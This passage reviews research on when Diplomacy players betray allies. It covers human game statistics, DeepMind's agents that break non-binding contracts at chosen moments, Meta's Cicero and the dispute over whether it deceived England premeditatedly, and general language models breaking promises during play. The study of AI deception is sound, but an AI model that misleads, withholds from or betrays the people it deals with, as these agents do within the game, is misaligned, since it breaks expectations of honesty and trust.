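In Burton's comparison, players who can negotiate win less often than players who can't, which is a little surprising for a game about talking. Negotiation lets players arrange a stab, but it also lets them unite against a leader, and the second use seems to matter slightly more. Burton's two groups may also have attracted different kinds of players.

Nelson's figures show that the number of survivors matters. In 63 of the 105 wins he counted, at least four players still owned centres when the game ended. Once only three players were left, about 75% of games ended in a draw. Nelson estimated this share by assuming that every survivor shared in a draw and that games with two survivors had earlier had three. He could not see how many players remained a year before the finish. Douglas Van Belle, who took part in the online discussion that Nelson summarises, argued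 that this earlier number is the one that matters in theory, because players made their decisions in that position.

These results suggest that a player who saves a stab until only one or two rivals remain has often waited too long. When three players remain, the two who are behind have a reason to defend together, but when five remain, a leader can still take centres from an ally while the others fight elsewhere. However, the figures don't show how many of the 105 winners had stabbed an ally, and weaker defenders could produce the same pattern.

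### In which year games finish

Burton found that games with free negotiation lasted a median of 11 game years, which means a finish in 1911, while games without negotiation lasted a median of 14. He expected solos to end sooner than draws, because a player stopped just short of 18 supply centers may keep trying for years, but in the games with negotiation the medians were the same. He attributes this to players declaring some draws well before a draw is inevitable.

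Tournament games are much shorter. In *How often do games draw?*, a player listed the finishing years of games at two events. The nine face-to-face games at Carnage in 2019 ended between the game years 1903 and 1907. The 18 games at its online version in 2020 ended between 1904 and 1910, ten of them in 1907. All five games in one round ended in 1907, and the player wondered whether a time limit had stopped them. At the 2019 event, the same player, who had flown nine hours to attend, was the only person to vote against a draw in 1904.

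An agreed draw in 1904 or 1906 removes the late turns on which a stab would be safest. Two allies who each fear a stab on the last turn can vote to end the game before then. Players may just want to go to the bar, as this player conceded, but the effect on the alliance is the same. Any study of last-turn stabs in tournaments would therefore have to leave out the many games that ended early, and the allies who trusted each other least may be the ones who most wanted to stop.

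### When players say they stab

In their own accounts, players give reasons that the orders can't show. We have only the players' word for these reasons, often the winner's, and players are less likely to recount a stab that failed.

Grantland's *The Board Game of the Alpha Nerds* describes the 2014 world championship in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. Thomas Haver, playing Russia, and Chris Brand, playing Turkey, allied at the start and fought the other players for more than eight hours. They were about to share a two-way draw when Haver saw that he could win outright on the next move. He attacked Brand, reached 18 centres and became world champion.

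Haver said that he had never won a solo before because he had always turned down the chance in order to keep his word. He thought his reputation for this made the stab possible. His earlier opportunities had also come late in the game, when an ally could not have punished him, so a safe opportunity alone had not been enough to make him betray an ally. The larger reward may have made the difference at the championship, since this solo won the title, although Haver did not give that as his reason. He told the magazine that he felt bad about the stab.

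The writer of the article was the target of such a decision. From the first turn he had allied with Brian Ecton, who played England, and he had ignored the other players' warnings. In 1909 a vote for a draw failed, and the others told him that Ecton had secretly voted against it. Ecton then refused to support his army in Spain, which left him close to elimination. By then he had little left to hurt Ecton with. Ecton argued that anyone who doesn't play for the solo is playing the game wrong, and most of the players the writer met agreed with him.

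Another winner, who played Germany in an online game, explained the timing of a stab in more detail. In 1909 Germany had 11 centres, and England, its ally, had left its Scandinavian centres undefended. The German player counted the centres within reach, came to 17, and decided it was too early to stab England. He spent that year arranging for England's and Turkey's units to move further from home and for his own to move closer to Paris, which he expected to be the eighteenth centre. In spring 1910 he attacked England and Turkey together and went from 12 centres to 20 within the year. He wrote that he had not finally decided to do it until the day before.

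His account never mentions a final game year. He waited to stab his allies until he could win within one season, because stopping at 17 centres would have left two angry allies with time to respond. He had already betrayed Italy earlier in the game, when attacking it was more useful than cooperating with it. Other soloists similarly advise considering whether a neighbour is vulnerable, how much longer its help will be needed, and how likely it is to spend the rest of the game seeking revenge. One says that vulnerability matters most at the start, and that later the decision depends on the whole board.

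Most of this testimony concerns games with no fixed end, or stabs that won the game. It supports the idea that players time a betrayal according to the victim's ability to respond. It offers much less evidence on whether they become more willing to betray simply because few turns remain.

### Counting stabs by game year

The most direct test would be to count attacks on allies in each game year, but none of these studies includes such a count, and there may be no published one. The records Niculae and colleagues used include the orders needed to make one.

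A count of betrayals would have to allow for the number of alliances still in force. If players break ten of 100 alliances in 1903 and five of 20 in 1910, the number of betrayals has halved, but the rate has risen from 10% to 25%.

Counting stabs by how many turns were left in the game would be misleading, because a stab that wins the game also ends it. Stabs would cluster near the finish even if no player considered how much time was left. A researcher could avoid this by comparing games with and without an announced end date, season by season from 1901. If the known deadline matters, the rates of stabbing in the two groups should diverge as it approaches. The researcher would also need to record how many units each victim had left, since a player who attacks an ally with one army in 1907 may have done so because the ally was weak, not because the deadline was near.

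## Negotiating agents that learn when to break an agreement

Researchers can't replay a human game to see whether a stab would have worked better a year earlier, but they can with artificial agents. Kramár and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind built agents that make agreements about their next orders, let some of them break those agreements, and searched for the best moment to do it. They tested the rules for breaking agreements over thousands of games, and because they had written those rules themselves, they did not have to guess at motives from the orders.

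### Agents that play without talking

The experiment began with agents that DeepMind had trained for no-press Diplomacy, a version of the game in which players can't communicate. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) describes the training. Each agent has two neural networks. The policy network suggests orders for a given position, and the value network estimates each player's chance of winning from it. Both networks first learned from records of human games, by predicting the orders people gave and the results, and then improved through games that the agents played among themselves.

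The agents choose their orders with a method called Sampled Best Response. The seven players have at least 10²¹ possible combinations of orders each turn, too many to check, so an agent draws a limited number of candidate orders from its policy network, along with several guesses at what the other six players will do. It works out the position each candidate would lead to under each guess, rates those positions with the value network, and picks the candidate with the highest average rating. DeepMind then trained new networks to imitate these choices and repeated the process.

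Training made the agents much stronger. An agent that only imitated people won 0.8% of its games against six copies of the strongest trained agent, whereas an equally strong agent would have won 14.3%. Training also made the agents less peaceful. Among pairs of powers close enough to attack each other, the trained agents left each other alone less often than the agents that imitated people.

The trained agents were still easy to exploit. Anthony and colleagues found that a player who could sample the agents' likely orders and respond to them won up to 48% of its games against six copies of an agent. A contract gives a player similar knowledge of a partner's next move.

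### Two kinds of contract

Kramár and colleagues added a round of negotiation before each set of orders. The agents negotiated by making contracts rather than using ordinary language. Each contract limits what two players may order on the coming turn.

Under the first set of rules, the Mutual Proposal protocol, the only contract available is a promise of peace. It forbids each player to move into a province the partner occupies, to enter or stay in a supply centre the partner owns, or to help another unit do either. The contract takes effect if both players propose it, and a player can be at peace with several others at once. To decide whether to propose peace, an agent simulates the coming turn once without the contract and once with both players bound by it. It proposes peace if its own estimated chance of winning is higher with the contract.

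The second set of rules, the Propose-Choose protocol, allows more detailed deals. Each player can offer every other player one contract, which lists the exact orders for every unit on both sides. Each player then chooses one contract from those it has offered or received, and two players have a deal only if they choose the same one. A player therefore has at most one partner per turn, and an offer that mostly benefits the proposer will probably lose to a fairer one from another player.

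The agents look for fair offers with the Nash bargaining solution, a rule from game theory that picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains. Suppose England and France each have a 15% chance of winning without a deal. One contract would raise these chances to 21% and 16%, and another would raise both to 18%. The products of the gains are 6 × 1 = 6 and 3 × 3 = 9, so the agents prefer the second contract. They also raise the 15% if either side could get a good deal from another player instead.

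Both kinds of contract last one turn. An agent can't promise to stay off a border until 1905 or offer a share in a draw. An alliance in these games is a series of short contracts that either partner can decline to renew. If France stops proposing peace and attacks Germany the same season, it breaks no contract, and the attack is closer to an open change of sides than to a stab. The figures on broken contracts leave out such attacks.

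### What contracts are worth when nobody can break them

In the first experiment, the agents, which Kramár and colleagues call Baseline Negotiators, could give only the orders that their contracts allowed. Each game had one to six of these agents, and the other players had the same networks but could not negotiate. The team played 10,000 games for each mixture.

Negotiators using the Propose-Choose protocol won up to 2.49 times as often as the silent agents, and those using peace contracts won up to 56% more often. The advantage grew with the number of negotiators, since each had more possible partners.

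The ratio of 2.49 makes the benefit to the negotiators look larger than it is. If six negotiators play one silent agent and every game has a winner, a ratio of 2.49 means that each negotiator wins about 15.6% of the games and the silent agent about 6.3%. An equal share would be 14.3%, so each negotiator gains only a little, mostly at the silent agent's expense.

### Agents that break contracts

Kramár and colleagues then made contracts non-binding, as agreements are under the official rules, and designed two agents that exploit this. Both negotiate exactly like a Baseline Negotiator.

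The Simple Deviator chooses its orders as if it had made no contract. It may keep a contract by chance, and it ignores what its partner has promised. Its advantage is that only its partner is bound by the contract.

The Conditional Deviator assumes that its partners will keep their contracts. It compares the best orders it can give on that assumption with the best orders that respect all of its own contracts, and breaks the contract if the first set gives it a higher estimated chance of winning. Under the Propose-Choose protocol, it knows where every unit of its partner will go, just as France knew where England's army was going after agreeing to support that army into Ruhr.

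The Simple Deviator won significantly more often than the Baseline Negotiators, and the Conditional Deviator won two to three times as often. A single deviator playing against six Baseline Negotiators would win a third of all games if it won three times as often as each of them.

These Baseline Negotiators were easy to betray because they treat every contract as binding and keep making contracts with a player who has already broken several. In this experiment, the shadow of the future gives players no reason to keep their promises, because nobody responds to a broken one. The Conditional Deviator's calculation also ignores possible responses. It simulates only one turn, and its value network was trained on games without contracts, so it could not learn how players respond when one is broken.

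### Shunning and sanctioning

The next agents respond when another player breaks a contract with them. Until that happens, they play exactly like Baseline Negotiators, so they keep the benefits of cooperation.

After a player breaks a contract, the milder type, the Binary Negotiator, makes that player no more offers and accepts none from them for the rest of the game, but it doesn't go out of its way to attack them.

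The other type, the Sanctioning Agent, also tries to make the deviator lose. An ordinary agent i chooses the orders that give it the highest estimated chance of winning, V_i. After player j breaks a contract with it, a Sanctioning Agent maximises

V_i − αV_j

for the rest of the game, where V_j is the deviator's chance of winning and α sets how much the agent cares about reducing it. If α is 0, the agent doesn't punish at all. If α is very large, it cares only about stopping the deviator. Kramár and colleagues set α to 1, so an agent will accept a loss of up to one percentage point in its own chance of winning to cost the deviator one point.

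For example, suppose France has broken a contract with Germany, and Germany is choosing between two sets of orders. The first gives Germany a 20% chance of winning and France 30%. The second gives Germany 18% and France 22%. Germany would normally choose the first, but as a Sanctioning Agent it subtracts France's chance from its own, which gives the first a score of −10 and the second −4. It therefore chooses the second, which lowers its own chance by two percentage points and France's by eight.

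Only the victim of a broken contract changes its behaviour. If France breaks only its contract with Germany, Italy goes on dealing with France as before, whereas a human playing Italy could treat France differently.

Binary Negotiators either beat Conditional Deviators or greatly reduced their advantage, though deviators could still win more often when few of the players were Binary Negotiators. Sanctioning Agents did better, and when they outnumbered the deviators, a deviator won much less often than a Sanctioning Agent.

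The scoring formula suggests why the number of contract breakers matters. When several players have broken contracts with a Sanctioning Agent, it subtracts all of their chances from its own chance, V_i. If all six opponents have done so, and the seven players' chances add up to 100%, its score is V_i − (100% − V_i), or 2V_i − 100%. This score ranks its possible orders the same way V_i alone does, so the agent can't single out any opponent for worse treatment and plays as if it were punishing nobody.

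### Choosing the moment

A Conditional Deviator breaks contracts for even a slight gain, so it starts to suffer retaliation early in the game. Kramár and colleagues wanted to know how much a more patient deviator could gain. A partner responds to a betrayal for the rest of the game, so a deviator can surprise each partner only once and must choose when.

The Learned Deviator plays as a Baseline Negotiator and keeps every contract until two conditions hold on the same turn. From then on, it plays as a Conditional Deviator. The conditions depend on two measures, which it calculates each turn from simulations with its own networks.

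The first is the immediate gain φ, which is the agent's estimated chance of winning with its best orders minus its chance with the best orders that respect its contracts. In the simple stab model, φ is the 0.15 that France gains by surprising Germany.

The second, ψ, measures how much the agent has to fear from retaliation. The agent finds the contract partner with the best chance of winning after the contract is broken. It then sets ψ to the smaller of that partner's chance and the combined chance of everybody except the partner and itself.

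If the strongest partner has little chance of winning, it probably has few units or badly placed ones, which is the familiar case of a victim too weak to retaliate much. The other number is small when only the agent and its partner still have a real chance of winning. The partner may then be strong, but it already has every reason to reduce the agent's chances, so provoking it changes little. The last two players on a board are in a similar position, because neither has anything to promise the other.

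The agent breaks its contract when φ is above one threshold and ψ is below another. The table uses invented positions, with thresholds of 5 points for φ and 8 points for ψ.

| Position | Agent's chance if it keeps the contract | Agent's chance if it breaks it | Strongest partner | Everybody else | φ | ψ | Breaks it? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Opening, seven equal powers | 14% | 17% | 13% | 70% | 3 | 13 | No |
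| Middle of the game, strong ally | 30% | 40% | 25% | 35% | 10 | 25 | No |
| Agent well ahead, weak ally | 60% | 68% | 6% | 26% | 8 | 6 | Yes |
| Two leaders left | 45% | 53% | 43% | 4% | 8 | 4 | Yes |

The second position offers the largest gain, but the agent waits because the ally could do it serious harm.

Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds by trying a grid of values and keeping the pair that worked best, without training a new network. For each pair, they played more than 40,000 games with one Learned Deviator against six Sanctioning Agents, halving the number of simulations per decision to save computing time. The best thresholds lie between two extremes. If they are very loose, the agent becomes a Conditional Deviator almost from the start, and a lone Conditional Deviator loses to a group of Sanctioning Agents. If they are very strict, it never breaks a contract and does exactly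 as well as its opponents.

### How late it breaks a contract, and how much it gains

These are the results for the best thresholds under each protocol.

| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average turn on which it first breaks a contract | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of those games, in turns | 101 | 110 |
| Share of those games that it wins | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Share of contracts kept, over all games | 99.8% | 99.7% |
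| Win rate compared with a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% higher | 1.0% higher |

In games where it betrays another player, the agent typically keeps its word for more than four-fifths of the game, and then usually has about a 50% chance of winning. But the betrayal doesn't account for most of those wins, because the conditions for breaking a contract favour positions in which the agent is already strong and would often have won anyway.

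The last row of the table gives a better idea of the gain. An agent that never broke a contract would be identical to its six opponents and would win 14.29% of games, assuming that each game has one winner. Winning 1.7% more often than a Sanctioning Agent raises that to about 14.49%, or two extra wins in every thousand games. Under Propose-Choose, the gain is about one extra win in a thousand. If, to take an invented figure, the agent broke a contract in one game in ten, it would have won about 51% of those games by keeping its contracts, compared with 53.1% when it broke one. If it broke a contract in only one game in fifty, the 51% would fall to about 43%. The actual share of games in which it broke a contract must be below about 27%, because otherwise it would have won more games after breaking a contract than it won altogether.

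Differences this small may be partly luck. Treating the games as independent, chance alone would typically move the ratio of win rates by roughly 1.4% in either direction over 40,000 games. Choosing the best of many pairs of thresholds also tends to favour lucky ones. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that sanctions remove nearly all the advantage of breaking contracts, but weaker evidence that a well-timed betrayal still gives a small advantage.

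The share of contracts kept is also a poor measure of how much a partner can trust the agent. A player that keeps 100 contracts and breaks the next one to win has kept 99% of them, but its partner still loses. Under Propose-Choose, a broken contract may not be a stab, because any order that differs from the agreed one counts as a break, even if a unit only holds when it should have given support. Under Mutual Proposal, breaking the peace always means moving on the partner's territory or units, staying in one of its centres, or helping another player do one of these. The 99.8% is therefore the better guide to how rarely the agent stabs.

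### The position, not the date

The Learned Deviator's betrayals come late in the game, even though its rule has no explicit term for time. The networks that estimate its two measures take in the board, the season and recent orders, but not the year. Early in the game, several partners are strong enough to punish the agent for breaking a contract. By turn 82, some of the players are usually much weaker, and one or two may be close to winning.

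The number of turns left supports this explanation. On average, 19 turns follow the first betrayal under Mutual Proposal and 17 under Propose-Choose. The main article doesn't define a turn. If a turn is a spring or fall set of orders, 19 turns are more than nine game years, longer than an entire game that stops after 1908. If retreats and winter adjustments also count, a year can have five turns, and 19 turns are nearly four years. Either way, the victims usually have time for revenge, so they presumably lack the strength for it or were already doing all they could against the agent.

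The games also seem to have had no end date near enough to affect play. In the earlier work, Anthony and colleagues stopped a game after about 80 game years if nobody had won, and split the points equally among the survivors, as in draw-size scoring. If the same rule applied here, a game would reach the limit only after at least 160 turns. A game of 101 turns lasted about 20 to 50 game years, depending on what counts as a turn. Games between Burton's online players, who could negotiate freely, lasted a median of 11 game years.

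This result comes partly from the design, however. Kramár and colleagues gave the agent two measures of the position and none of time, so it could not have learned to consider how much of the game was left. The experiment shows that players can have good reason to betray late in a game even if they never think about the time remaining, but not that a deadline would make no difference. On the final fall turn of a game with an end date, the Learned Deviator might decline to betray a partner because that partner was strong, even though nobody could punish it.

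The agent's betrayals may also come late partly because a betrayal that wins the game ends it, as with human stabs. The article doesn't give the average length of games in which the agent kept all its contracts, so we can't tell how much of the lateness this explains.

Bachrach and Kramár (2022) write in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, a short account for general readers, that the agent breaks a contract only when the gain is high enough and others' ability to retaliate is low enough. This omits betrayals between two leaders, where the partner can still do a lot of damage but is no longer a real ally. The published averages don't separate these betrayals from those where retaliation would be weak, so the explanation may fit only some of them.

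Kramár and colleagues find it striking that people also keep promises for a long time and then break one at a crucial moment late in the game. They suggest that Diplomacy rewards this because its rules make betrayal profitable when the victim would find it hard to respond. This is plausible, and it fits Hazelton's advice to stab only a player who cannot retaliate. But the researchers built that advice into the agent when they chose what it should measure. The search then found the best level for each threshold, and at those levels the agent broke contracts rarely and late. For evidence about people, the researchers cite Niculae and colleagues, whose main comparison can't show whether betrayals tend to come late.

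### Why sanctions are not quite stable

Kramár and colleagues conclude that a group of Sanctioning Agents is only near equilibrium, and they see two ways in which it could drift.

The Learned Deviator does slightly better than the Sanctioning Agents, so any Sanctioning Agent would gain a little by becoming one. A Sanctioning Agent never breaks a contract, so it passes up late betrayals that its partners could do little to punish.

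Punishing a betrayal also hurts the punisher. When Germany accepts an 18% chance of winning instead of 20% to hurt France, only Germany bears that loss, but the deterrent protects everybody who makes contracts with France. If betrayals are rare, Germany seldom has to punish. As they become more common, an agent gains more by no longer punishing. When fewer agents punish, betrayers gain more, and cooperation can gradually erode.

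Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can be fully stable, partly because the Grim Strategy's threat is worth carrying out. But a Sanctioning Agent carries out its threat only because its designers set α to 1. A player that cared only about winning might prefer to make a new deal instead.

Kramár and colleagues suggest that agents may need more mechanisms to keep cooperating as they learn, such as playing several games against the same opponents or tracking reputations.

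### What the agents could not do

Each game was independent, so a Learned Deviator that broke a contract with Germany in one game faced no retaliation for it in the next. The agents' treatment of contracts therefore shows what retaliation within a single game can achieve by itself. Betrayal was also safer for these agents than it is for people who meet again at tournaments.

The researchers trained the networks to play without contracts, then added negotiation and kept the networks fixed throughout the experiments. A Sanctioning Agent could therefore not learn to anticipate a betrayal and, for example, move a unit back to its border once its partner's position met the conditions for a stab. Agents that learned such precautions might make late betrayals less profitable or provoke earlier ones. Only the Learned Deviator adapted to its opponents, by adjusting its thresholds.

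All the players also used the same networks, so a deviator simulated its partners' next moves with the policy they were using. This probably made its forecasts more accurate than those of a human player or an agent with a different design. Against less predictable partners, it might misjudge both the gain from a betrayal and the danger of retaliation.

The agents made no mistakes in writing their orders, so a broken contract was always deliberate. A Sanctioning Agent punishes any broken contract for the rest of the game, without evidence of intent. Among people, the same rule would punish a player who wrote "Hol" instead of "HEL" as harshly as one who had planned a stab for a year, and a single slip would end a useful alliance. The experiments don't measure how much harm this would do.

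A contract also makes clear what each side has promised and whether it has kept its word. Players who negotiate in ordinary language can make vague promises, explain a hostile move as a misunderstanding, or blame somebody else. They can also offer things these contracts couldn't express, such as an alliance until the end of the game.

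## Cicero and general language models at the Diplomacy board

DeepMind's agents could only make contracts with exact terms. Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, negotiated in ordinary English with people, who could be vague, change their minds or lie. Researchers still disagree about how honest it was. Since Cicero, others have had general-purpose language models play Diplomacy without training them for it.

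### The 2022 league

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games against 82 anonymous people in an online league on webDiplomacy. Meta AI reports that Cicero sent an average of 130 messages a game and scored more than twice its opponents' average, with a mean of 25.8% of the points against about 12.4% for each of the other six players. It ranked tenth of 83 in average score, and second among the 19 players with at least five games.

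Meta waited until the experiment was over to tell the players in these games that one of their opponents was a program. Brown and colleagues explain that in an earlier trial without talking, several players had tried to identify the agent so they could attack it. In the league, players had no such reason to single Cicero out.

Play stopped after the 1908 game year, and sum-of-squares scoring divided the points. Under these rules, a player usually gains by stabbing an equally strong ally across an open border on the last turn.

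### What a last-turn stab was worth to Cicero

To choose its orders, Cicero first forecasts what the other players will do, using the conversations it has had with them. It then compares up to 35 candidate sets of orders for its own units and picks the set *a* with the highest value of

u(a) + 0.003 × log τ(a).

Here u(a) is Cicero's expected share of the points, and τ(a) is the estimated probability that a human player would give those orders after the same conversations. The second term favours orders that fit what the players have said to each other.

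The second term is small. Suppose that, after a friendly conversation, the model gives loyal orders a probability of 50% and a stab 1%. The term then favours the loyal orders by 0.003 × log 50, or about 1.2 percentage points of the score. In the earlier example of two allies with 11 centres each, stabbing a loyal partner on the last turn gained 8.2 points, so Cicero would choose that stab if it was among the candidates.

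Cicero estimates its expected share with a neural network that takes the year and the scoring system as inputs. The networks behind DeepMind's Learned Deviator did not take the year as an input. Cicero's network could learn that capturing a centre in 1908 is safe, while capturing one in 1904 may start a war. Its inputs also include the board and recent orders but not messages, so it can learn that players hit back after an attack, but it can't account for a promise made to a particular victim.

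These are inferences from the design and don't show how Cicero behaved in 1908. The paper's supplement charts the number of messages by game year, but not the number of stabs or broken promises.

### How Meta tied its words to its moves

Before Cicero writes a message, it plans its own orders and chooses desired orders for the recipient. Both sets steer the language model that writes the message. Cicero plans a single set of orders for itself, which is meant to keep its messages consistent with its moves.

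To train Cicero, Meta had to infer which orders human players had in mind when they wrote messages in past games. Lies made this harder, so the researchers removed the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive. For each turn, they estimated how likely someone was to write "you lied to me last turn" at the start of the next one. With this change, the inferred orders matched hand-labelled ones for 97% of a small set of messages, up from 93%.

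During play, a filter blocked messages that would make a reader think Cicero's planned orders were less likely. In a test, it caught 65% of the messages that contradicted the plan, but there were only 20 such messages. In the league, it blocked nearly 19% of the messages it checked.

An ally can still be misled despite these measures. Cicero revises its plan as new messages arrive, so a statement that was accurate when sent may be wrong by the time Cicero submits its orders. In the league's fast games, Cicero also planned only the current turn. For later turns, it relied on a model that imitates what people tend to talk about. A promise to leave a border alone next year therefore had no real plan behind it, and such promises matter most to an ally who fears a late stab.

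Cicero could also withhold information. When the choice of message made a real difference to its expected score, it wrote eight candidates and discarded the three that would hurt it most. Brown and colleagues compare this to not announcing that you are about to play rock in rock-paper-scissors. An ally who is told nothing false can still lose a home centre, which is a stab by the usual definition.

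### The dispute over premeditation

Meta claimed that Cicero would never intentionally backstab an ally. Peter Park, Simon Goldstein and colleagues disputed this in a 2024 survey of deception by AI systems. Their main example is a game in which Cicero played France. It agreed with Germany to move against the North Sea, then told England it would help defend England there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany the plan could go ahead.

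Park and colleagues call the betrayal premeditated because Cicero agreed on the attack with Germany before it offered to help England. If Cicero had made the offer first and later found a better plan, Meta could say that Cicero had changed its plan.

Cicero's design suggests how this could happen without a component built to lie. An offer to help if somebody invades is conditional and may not correspond to any order for the current turn, so a filter that compares messages with planned orders would have little to compare it with. This is only a possible explanation, but it shows that the two sides may be describing different things. Meta's claim is about how Cicero chooses its words, while Park and colleagues look at what those words led England to expect. On that question their reading is more convincing, because England was worse off for believing the offer, however Cicero came to make it.

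A few selected conversations can't show how often Cicero misled people, or whether it did so more often than its human opponents. They are also weak evidence about the endgame, since a player can arrange a double-cross in any year.

### Counting broken commitments

For *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran 24 games with two to four people in each and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. Games usually stopped after 14 movement turns, at the end of 1907. Unlike Meta, the researchers told the players beforehand that they would be facing a program.

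The researchers trained a parser, a program that turns a sentence into a structured statement of its meaning, to find the orders that players said they would give. They counted a commitment as broken if the player's final orders did not include the order they had promised.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cicero to people | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
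| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.58% |
| People to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.22% |
| People to people | 2,276 | 35 | 1.54% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people are more deceptive than Cicero, and people did break commitments about twice as often per message. But this is mainly because Cicero sent more messages, about 205 per seat in each game compared with 107 for a person. Each copy of Cicero broke about 1.3 commitments a game, and each person about 1.4.

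The detector was also unreliable. In a check of about 4,800 messages, only 51% of the cases it flagged were real broken commitments, and it found 71% of the real ones. The comparison between people and Cicero would still hold if these errors affected both equally, but people and Cicero write differently, so we can't assume that they did.

The method also misses the promises at issue in the dispute. It only recognises commitments to specific moves and only looks back as far as the previous message. In one game, a person playing Italy deceptively agreed to an alliance with Cicero, which was playing Turkey, and the detector missed it. It might well have missed the offer to defend England too. But it does count a player as breaking a commitment if they agree to one move and then make a different one to meet an unexpected threat. The figures in the table therefore measure how closely moves follow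 words. They don't count stabs or separate the results for 1907 from those for 1901.

However, the players suspected that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. They were poor judges, though, and spotted only five of the 45 lies that people told each other.

People also lied to Cicero more often than to each other. They marked 5.3% of their messages to it as lies (273 messages), compared with 2.0% of their messages to other people (45 messages). By the end of a game, players could identify the program fairly reliably. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players felt free to lie to Cicero because they believed it does not hold grudges. If so, the shadow of the future affected their behavior, because they lied more when they did not expect later retaliation. They may also have minded lying to a machine less.

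Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but conversation seems to have contributed little to its strength. In 180 games among copies of Cicero, playing France instead of a middling power such as Russia added 2.8 supply centres, while the most useful form of communication added 0.2. Brown and colleagues likewise found that letting one copy send many more messages hardly helped it against six others. Cicero's results are therefore weak evidence that either honesty or deception wins games.

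### General models and the promises they make

Cicero's training depended on records of tens of thousands of human games. *Democratizing Diplomacy*, a 2025 preprint by Alexander Duffy, Samuel Paech and colleagues that later appeared at the AAAI conference, presents software that lets ordinary language models play without such training. The software describes the board in text, passes messages between the models and submits their orders. In the main tests, the model under study always played France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. The models negotiated for three rounds before each set of orders, and games could run until the game year 1925.

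The researchers tracked the promises each of four models made over eight games. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises in France's messages and sorted them into four types. A second copy compared each promise with the orders that followed. The average share of broken promises ranged from 35.2% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.

The next table gives the share of each type of promise that the models broke. The last column, calculated from the published figures, shows how many of all the promises were broken promises of defence or neutrality.

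| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support | Broken defence and neutrality promises, as a share of all promises |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% | 15.0% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% | 15.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% | 15.6% |

All four models broke most of their promises to support another player's unit or to join an attack, but usually kept promises not to attack or interfere. The researchers see this as a sign that models understand which promises would limit them most and break those.

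A simpler explanation is that a model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, and these models often did nothing. With an early version of the prompts, Mistral-Small ordered its units to hold 58.9% of the time. Supporting another player, however, requires an exact order. *Democratizing Diplomacy* reproduces the prompts, which include a warning that the list of possible orders leaves out support for other players' units, so a model had to work out those orders itself. It could therefore sincerely promise support and then fail to write the order.

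Between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid. Errors at this rate would break 6% to 14% of promises that depend on one order and, if the errors are independent, about 12% to 26% of promises that depend on two. The models broke 60% to 78% of their support and attack promises, so invalid orders can't be the whole explanation. But orders to support a foreign unit are harder to write than most, so their error rate may be higher.

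Some of the promises may have been only suggestions. The first GPT-4o judge was instructed to count phrases such as "Let's..." and "We should..." as implicit agreements. Under that rule, if France suggested an attack on England, got no reply and so dropped the idea, it could be counted as breaking a promise.

The check on the judges was limited too. On 50 messages, three of them agreed 84% of the time, but chance alone would have produced about 68% agreement. Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.5, conventionally a moderate level. All three judges were copies of GPT-4o with different randomness settings, so the test shows how consistent GPT-4o is with itself, not how often it is right.

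The researchers did not apply the same judges to games between people, so we don't know what rate would be normal for a human France. The 35% to 51% here can't be compared with Cicero's 0.76%, because the first is a share of promises and the second is a share of all messages.

The differences between models are somewhat better evidence, because all four faced the same judges. Kimi-K2 made more promises of joint attack than the others, and models often break those. But if it had made each type of promise as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash did, its overall rate of broken promises would have fallen only from 51.2% to about 48%. It also broke defence promises more than twice as often as Gemini did. However, each model played only eight games, all as France, whose neighbours and chances to expand differ from those of, say, Austria.

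### Broken promises and timed stabs

Most of these broken promises were probably not stabs, because they include support that never came as well as attacks. Broken promises of defence and neutrality, which make up between 7% and 16% of all the promises, are the most likely to involve an attack on a trusting partner, though some of these may be failures to protect someone. A few broken promises of joint attack may also have been stabs, if France attacked its partner instead of their target.

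A timed stab is a narrower case, in which the attacker keeps its word while the alliance is useful and breaks it when the victim can no longer respond effectively. To find one, a researcher would need to know the year, the position and the earlier promises. The published rates combine all the years from 1901 to as late as 1925, and they are based on comparing each promise only with the next set of orders. If a model promised peace in 1915, kept it for nine years and attacked in 1924 without renewing the promise, the judges would not count a broken promise.

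The researchers nevertheless write that sophisticated timing of betrayal emerges in these models without special training. Their statistics don't support this, and their detailed examples provide only limited support. In one example, Kimi-K2, playing France, threatened Italy in fall 1906 and demanded that it withdraw its armies. Italy complied. France invaded anyway in spring 1908, noting privately that an army in Tuscany was well placed to take Rome. Italy's withdrawal mattered to the invasion, but the date probably didn't, since the game could have lasted another 17 years.

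In a second example, Kimi-K2 played Turkey and OpenAI's o3 played Russia. Russia offered a ceasefire in return for Constantinople. Turkey gave up the city, and Russia used its new position to move on Ankara. Before Turkey lost its last centre in 1905, Russia asked it to disband its remaining fleet and promised in return an honourable exit and no trouble in future games. Turkey accepted. It had no means left to enforce the promise, and Russia could not have kept the part about future games because the software carried nothing over from one game to the next.

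Both victims had made themselves easy to attack by giving way to a threat. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate how Kimi-K2 behaves with weaker and stronger opponents, so the examples aren't evidence of how often such attacks happen.

### Allies who become enemies

After each round of negotiation, every model rated its relationship with each other power on a scale from enemy (−2) to ally (+2). Most ratings were neutral at the start. As models other than Claude Opus 4 gained centres, they came to rate the other powers as enemies. The other powers' ratings of a growing model also fell, but stayed closer to neutral than its ratings of them.

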